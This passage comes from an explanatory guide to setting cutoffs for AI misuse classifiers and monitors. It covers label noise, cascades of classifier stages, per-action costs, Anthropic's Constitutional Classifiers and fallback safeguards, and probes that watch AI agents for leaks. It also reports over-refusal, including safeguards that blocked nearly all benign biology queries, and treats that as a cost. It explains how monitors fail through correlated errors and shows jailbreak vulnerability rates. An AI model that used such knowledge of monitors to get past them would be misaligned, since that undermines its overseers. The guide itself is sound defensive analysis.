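*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes two small models from Astroware AI that screen requests for harm, gives an idea of how bad labels can be. The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their models disagreed with the labels of an English benchmark. They judged the label wrong in 731 cases, the model wrong in 648, and 41 cases ambiguous. Most of the wrong labels marked harmless requests as harmful, such as requests for a joke about men and for a plan for world domination. The label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses, compared with 3%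 of the apparent false alarms.

After the developers corrected these labels, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. Its false positive rate fell less, from 4.3% to 3.2%, almost entirely because the corrected set had more benign requests.

The exact figures are open to doubt. The developers judged the labels by their own written policy, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements about what should count as harmful. They also reviewed only the cases where model and label differed, so a harmless request that both the benchmark and the model had marked as harmful still counted as a correct catch. Such a review can only improve the model's score. The developers call the corrected figures conservative because they did not review every failure, but they overlook the mistakes that the model and the benchmark shared.

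A fairly good classifier would still be expected to produce this lopsided pattern. It catches most of the truly harmful requests, so many of the requests it lets through that are labeled "harmful" are mislabeled. A team that measures a surprisingly low recall should therefore have a second person check each apparent miss before it moves the cutoff. In a random sample of 10,000, that is about 100 requests. If the second reviewer also wrongly confirms 1% of benign requests, independently of the first, about one false case will remain for each real one. In practice more false cases will remain, because an ambiguous request is likely to mislead both reviewers.

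### Noise in tuned cutoffs

Even with perfect labels and the right mix in the test set, the cutoff that maximises a metric varies from sample to sample, and it varies a great deal when there are few positives. The simulation by Holzmann and Klar mentioned in the section on MCC covers five sample sizes, all at a base rate of 2.5%. The table gives the average best δ for MCC and its standard deviation. The last column gives recall at cutoffs one standard deviation below and above the average δ, calculated from their model, in which the means are two standard deviations apart.

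| Cases in the sample | Positives | Best δ for MCC | Recall at the lower and higher cutoff | Highest MCC found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 12 | 17.6 ± 13.5 | 62% and 24% | 0.525 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 16.1 ± 10.4 | 55% and 26% | 0.464 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 13.7 ± 6.3 | 50% and 31% | 0.433 |
| 32,000 | 800 | 12.7 ± 3.6 | 46% and 35% | 0.422 |
| 128,000 | 3,200 | 12.4 ± 2.2 | 44% and 37% | 0.418 |

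With a dozen positives, chance alone can decide whether a detector catches a quarter of the harm or more than half. Holzmann and Klar attribute this spread partly to the flatness of MCC near its maximum, where quite different cutoffs score almost equally well. Small chance differences in the sample then decide which cutoff scores highest. A poorly chosen cutoff may therefore lower MCC very little on live traffic while changing recall a lot.

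Small samples also make the classifier look better than it is. The average highest MCC is 0.525 with 500 cases and 0.418 with 128,000, although the detector is the same, because the search picks the cutoff that happens to score best in that sample. A team that reports the maximum from its tuning set should expect a lower figure on new data. The average cutoff is also too strict in small samples, at 17.6 compared with 12.4.

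At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample would need about 32 million requests to include 3,200 harmful ones. A team can use a much smaller sample of ordinary traffic if it adds harmful examples from elsewhere and weights the two groups to match the base rate. It still has to find those harmful examples, and they have to resemble the harmful requests in real traffic.

Credit records show both noise and genuine drift in the best cutoff. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* kept one model's scores for 42,014 borrowers who had repaid, and reduced the number who had fallen seriously behind in steps from 2,986 to 42. The best cutoff ranged from 0.07 to 0.71 for MCC and from 0.16 to 0.71 for F1. As the section on F1 explained, the scores stayed on the scale of the original 6.6% base rate throughout. On that scale, a score of 0.71 corresponds to a likelihood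 ratio of about 34. When one borrower in 1,000 defaults, that is only about a 3% chance of default, so the cutoff is much less demanding than it looks.

Theory predicts part of the rise for a fixed scale, and part is probably chance. Across 500 random resamples of the data in the rarest case, the best cutoffs for F1 varied widely, and many were above 0.70. With only 42 defaults, the range from 0.16 to 0.71 can't be taken to measure drift alone.

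Cutoffs that depend on benign scores vary far less from sample to sample. In the running example, an operator could use 100,000 unlabelled live requests to find the cutoff that limits false alarms to 0.1%. That cutoff would depend on the hundred or so highest scores, nearly all from benign requests, and recall would vary by only about one percentage point.

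## Cutoffs in systems with several stages

The rules so far set one cutoff for one kind of flag, but few deployed systems work that way. An operator can respond to a suspicious request by logging it, passing it to a stronger classifier, asking a person to read it, refusing it or banning the account. A benign user will notice a ban but not a log entry, so each response needs its own cutoff, even if all of them use the same score.

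*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a classifier in CrowdStrike's Falcon security software that looks for intruders searching a company's user directory. The classifier applies three cutoffs to one score. The low cutoff catches as many malicious searches as possible while averaging less than one false alarm per customer per day, and the medium cutoff halves that limit. The high cutoff minimizes false alarms while catching at least 30% of malicious searches. Analysts can then treat the three alert levels with different urgency.

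### A cutoff for each action

The cost rule extends to several actions if the operator lines them up from mildest to harshest and looks at what each step adds. A step up is worth taking when

odds of harm > extra cost to a benign user / extra harm prevented.

If one step's cutoff comes out lower than the cutoff of the step before it, the action between them is never the best choice.

The table applies this to the running example at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, with invented losses. A wrongful refusal is a loss of 1 and a missed harmful request is a loss of 1,000. Letting a weaker model answer is a loss of 0.1 if the user is benign, and prevents 80% of the damage if the request is harmful. A ban adds a loss of 500 if the user is benign, and prevents four further harmful requests if the user is not.

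| Step | Extra cost to a benign user | Extra harm prevented | Probability cutoff | Raw cutoff | Harmful requests above it | Benign requests above it, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a weaker model | 0.1 | 800 | 0.012% | 1.57 | 92 | 57,700 |
| Refuse | 0.9 | 200 | 0.45% | 2.77 | 59 | 2,800 |
| Ban as well | 500 | 4,000 | 11% | 3.88 | 19 | 53 |

For this detector, the cutoff that maximises F1 is far too strict for refusals, but at these costs it happens to be almost exactly right for bans.

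Logging affects users little except for some loss of privacy, so its best cutoff may be zero, so that everything is logged. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose a mild action and a low cutoff. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In early data, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, and that this margin is much larger than for earlier models. Fable 5.1 has a wider margin because, Anthropic says, it is more capable at cyber tasks.

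The formula supports both choices. The cutoff is lower for a more capable model, which can do more damage, and for a milder action. But the benefit of falling back depends on how much less damage the weaker model can do. Biology requests now fall back to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If Opus 5 gives an attacker more help than the previous fallback model did, falling back prevents less harm, and the operator has more reason to refuse.

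A wide margin affects many legitimate users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Raising the old classifier's cutoff would also have reduced fallbacks, but would have let through more harmful requests.

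The action can also differ by category. On Opus 5, flagged cybersecurity requests fall back to another model, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic charges users for requests that a classifier stops before any reply only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

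What the operator should count also depends on what a flag triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that monitors AI agents for leaks. If a flag sends one call to a reviewer, the share of calls flagged determines the workload. If a flag stops the agent, the operator should count the episodes with at least one flag. At a nominal rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes had at least one. The figure would have been 69% if flags were independent, but they clustered in the same episodes. A stricter cutoff, which flagged about one in twenty episodes without a leak, caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak. That cutoff was set on the test episodes, and one set on the training episodes didn't transfer to them.

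### When a second look pays

Escalating a request buys information about it. Suppose a second look costs s, catches a share r₂ of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags a share q₂ of the benign ones. Let p be the probability of harm after the first stage, and measure costs in wrongful refusals, so that a miss costs R. Compared with letting the request through, the expected gain from a second look is

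p × r₂ × R − (1 − p) × q₂ − s.

The first term is the harm it prevents, the second is the benign requests it refuses, and the third is its price. For small p, escalating pays when p is above about

(s + q₂) / (r₂ × R).

If R is 1,000 and the second look costs a thousandth of a wrongful refusal, catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones, the cutoff is a probability of about 1 in 82,000. That is well below the base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the operator should escalate even some requests that look safer than average. In the running example, the raw cutoff is 0.80.

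The first stage also has an upper cutoff, above which the operator should refuse a request without sending it to the second stage. This second stage clears a tenth of the harmful requests it receives. Once p exceeds about 1% (a raw score of 3.03), those misses outweigh the wrongful refusals that the second stage would prevent.

| System, with R = 1,000 | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests refused | Second looks |
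|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 2.27 | 77 | 11,700 | 0 |
| Escalate from 0.80 to 3.03, refuse above | 94 | 3,300 | 211,000 |

The second system is better on both kinds of error, provided that the two stages make independent mistakes.

Human review is worthwhile only if it costs less than the mistakes it is expected to prevent. If a review costs more than a wrongful refusal, it is never worth using to decide on a refusal, because refusing without review would cost less. The same review can be worthwhile before a ban, where mistakes cost more. For example, if a review costs as much as two wrongful refusals, confirms 95% of harmful cases and wrongly confirms 1% of benign ones, then with the ban costs from the earlier table it is worthwhile once the probability of harm passes about 0.2%. Banning without review would require a probability of 11%.

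Operators often set the first cutoff by limiting how much benign traffic goes to the next stage. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studies this approach in a system for detecting web attacks, where a fast model closes each request as benign, raises an alert or escalates it to a slower model. Escalation is the useful result for an attack that the fast model doesn't recognise. However, the slower model may still miss the attack, so the share of these attacks escalated is an upper limit on the share that the whole system detects. Google's Gemini probes can similarly defer to a language model.

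### The base rate after the first stage

A first stage changes the base rate for the second. Suppose 0.01% of requests are harmful, and the first stage passes on 5.5% of all requests and 95% of the harmful ones. Of a million requests, 55,000 reach the second stage and 95 of those are harmful, so the base rate there is about 0.17%.

The second stage's probabilities have to match this new base rate. With R = 1,000, the second stage should refuse a request if the probability of harm is above 0.1%. The table shows the probabilities it would give to two escalated requests under three assumptions. The likelihood ratios are for the second stage's own evidence.

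| Base rate assumed by the second stage | Probability at a likelihood ratio of 0.1 | Probability at a likelihood ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 9% | 67% |
| 0.17% (escalated traffic) | 0.017% | 0.35% |
| 0.01% (all traffic) | 0.001% | 0.02% |

The correct cutoff on the likelihood-ratio scale is 0.58, which allows the first request and refuses the second. A classifier calibrated on all traffic would have a cutoff of 10 and allow both requests, while one calibrated on a balanced set would have a cutoff of 0.001 and refuse both.

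Changing the first cutoff therefore means recalibrating the second stage. If the operator lowers that cutoff so that the first stage escalates 10% of traffic and 98% of harm, the base rate of harm in the escalated traffic drops to about 0.1%.

Even the correct 0.17% is an average. A request that barely reached the second stage is less likely to be harmful than one that got there with a very high score, so discarding the first score loses useful information. If the stages' errors are independent, the operator can combine the scores by multiplying their likelihood ratios or, equivalently, adding the logarithms of those ratios.

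### When both stages make the same mistakes

If two stages must both flag a request before the system acts, and their errors are independent, overall recall is the product of their recalls and the overall false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates. Their likelihood ratios therefore multiply too. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives this derivation and warns that the independence assumption often fails, because two judges from the same model family tend to get the same inputs wrong. As their errors overlap more, the second judge's likelihood ratio falls towards 1, the value at which its verdict adds no information.

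A small overlap between the stages is enough to cause most of the loss in performance. For example, a second stage might catch 90% of harmful requests and flag 1% of benign ones, but repeat the first stage's flag on some share of the requests it receives.

| Share of requests on which it repeats the first stage | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
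| 0% | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 2% | 45 |
| 10% | 91% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| 50% | 95% | 50.5% | 1.9 |

When both stages have to agree before a request is flagged, the misses they share do no extra harm, so the number of harmful requests flagged rises slightly. The loss comes from harmless requests that both stages flag.

An operator who tests the second stage only on ordinary traffic can miss how much its false alarms overlap with the first stage's. Suppose the second stage flags 0.1% of benign requests in that test, and the first stage escalates 5.5% of benign traffic. If their false alarms are independent, the combined system flags only 0.0055% of benign requests. If the first stage escalates every benign request that the second stage would flag, the combined rate stays at 0.1%, and the second stage flags 1.8% of the benign requests it receives. The first stage then saves computing but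 prevents no false alarms. To find out which case applies, the operator has to measure the second stage's false alarm rate on benign requests that the first stage escalated.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has described in unusual detail how it sets cutoffs in such a system, which guards its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype with cutoffs so low that it refused about 44% of traffic. For an improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, they tried combinations of cutoffs for two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) within set limits on false positives. In a sample of 5,000 live conversations, this version increased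 refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, compares four later systems. Two of them had cutoffs at which they each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One was the "last generation" system, which is a new implementation of the 2025 design, and the other was a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt.

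In the two-stage cascade, Anthropic set each cutoff by a different rule. It chose the second stage's cutoff so that this classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat. It set the first stage's cutoff low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which in effect set a minimum recall. With that cutoff, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second but handles every exchange, so it accounts for 77% of the total cost.

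The production-grade system replaces the first classifier with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. If the probe's score passes a cutoff, a second classifier evaluates the exchange. The final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. In a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

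| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

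A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The production-grade system has the lowest rate of these vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the system were no more robust than the last generation, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of queries, and would find at most one about 12% of the time. The cost saving is much more certain.

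Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third from the previous generation, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the cascade refused fewer queries than the production-grade system did. The 0.38% figure also came from conversations rather than queries, and from classifiers with different training and cutoffs.

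All three systems with cutoffs set to flag 0.1% of WildChat refused less than 0.1% of live traffic. The single classifier refused 0.038% and the cascade 0.036%, even though the cascade's first stage screened out 90% of traffic. If the two stages' false alarms had been independent, the cascade should have refused far less. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had also updated the underlying models, but it suggests that the two stages tended to flag the same benign requests.

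Probes may help with this problem. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's and the external classifier's scores also let fewer attacks through than using either alone. But these results are for harmful requests, so they don't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on different benign requests.

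None of these cutoffs came from maximising F1 or MCC, so they avoid the drift those metrics cause. But the flag rate doesn't measure how many of the refusals are correct. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and the production-grade system catches every one. It flags 500 of every million requests, and only ten of those are harmful, so 98% of its flags are false. Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two figures are almost equal when harm is this rare, but neither measures how much harm gets through.

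### Evidence from a whole account

A single request rarely provides enough evidence for a ban, but an account's history may. If flags are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is harmful, and each flag is 50 times as likely on a message from a harmful account as on one from a benign account.

| Flags | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the account is harmful |
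|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 3 | 125,000 | 93% |

With the invented costs from earlier, where a ban pays above 11%, two flags would be enough.

This calculation assumes that the account sent only the flagged messages. Unflagged messages are also evidence, usually that the user is benign. If the classifier flags 1% of benign messages, a benign user who sends 300 has about a 58% chance of getting at least three flags. An operator who bans accounts after a fixed number of flags will therefore mostly ban heavy users.

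Flags on one account also tend to be correlated. For example, a toxicologist may set off a chemical-weapons classifier every day for the same innocent reason. Suppose the classifier flags half of the messages from harmful accounts and 1% of those from benign accounts, which gives the likelihood ratio of 50. Suppose also that 1% of benign users are specialists who have half of their messages flagged, while other benign users have 0.5% flagged. The chance that three messages from a random benign user all get flagged is then about 1 in 800, almost entirely because of the specialists. For a harmful account, it is 1 in 8. Three flags therefore have a combined likelihood ratio of 100, instead of the 125,000 they would have if they were independent, and the account has a 1% chance of being harmful instead of 93%.

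In this example, the ratio can't rise above 100 however many flags there are, because the specialists' messages set off the classifier as often as an attacker's do. The operator needs another kind of evidence, such as a human review or proof of who the user is. Anthropic says it is working to factor "account trust signals" into its safeguards, and it offers verified life-science organisations access with fewer restrictions on biology. Such signals change the odds before any message is scored. If verified accounts send harmful requests a tenth as often as others, their best likelihood-ratio cutoff is ten times as high, which reduces false alarms for them but also lowers recall.

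A simpler way to allow for related flags is to set the cutoff using whole traces, each the record of a complete task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) takes the highest score in each trace of a calibration set and puts the cutoff at the 90th percentile of those scores. The calibration therefore already accounts for long traces and clustered alarms. On harmful tasks split into many steps, the monitors' recall ranged from 75% to 93%, but their first flag fell within the intended stretch of the task in only 17% to 50% of cases. The 17% to 50% range understates detection because the labels count flags on preparatory steps as too early.

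Using only the highest score, though, misses evidence that builds up gradually. In the running example, a request with a raw score of 2 has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, too little for a refusal at R = 1,000. Five such requests from one account, if independent, have a combined ratio of about 1,800, which raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 15%. An operator who adds up log-likelihood ratios would notice such an account, but would also be more vulnerable to the toxicologist problem. The final cutoff should therefore be based on the totals of real benign accounts, with specialists well represented.
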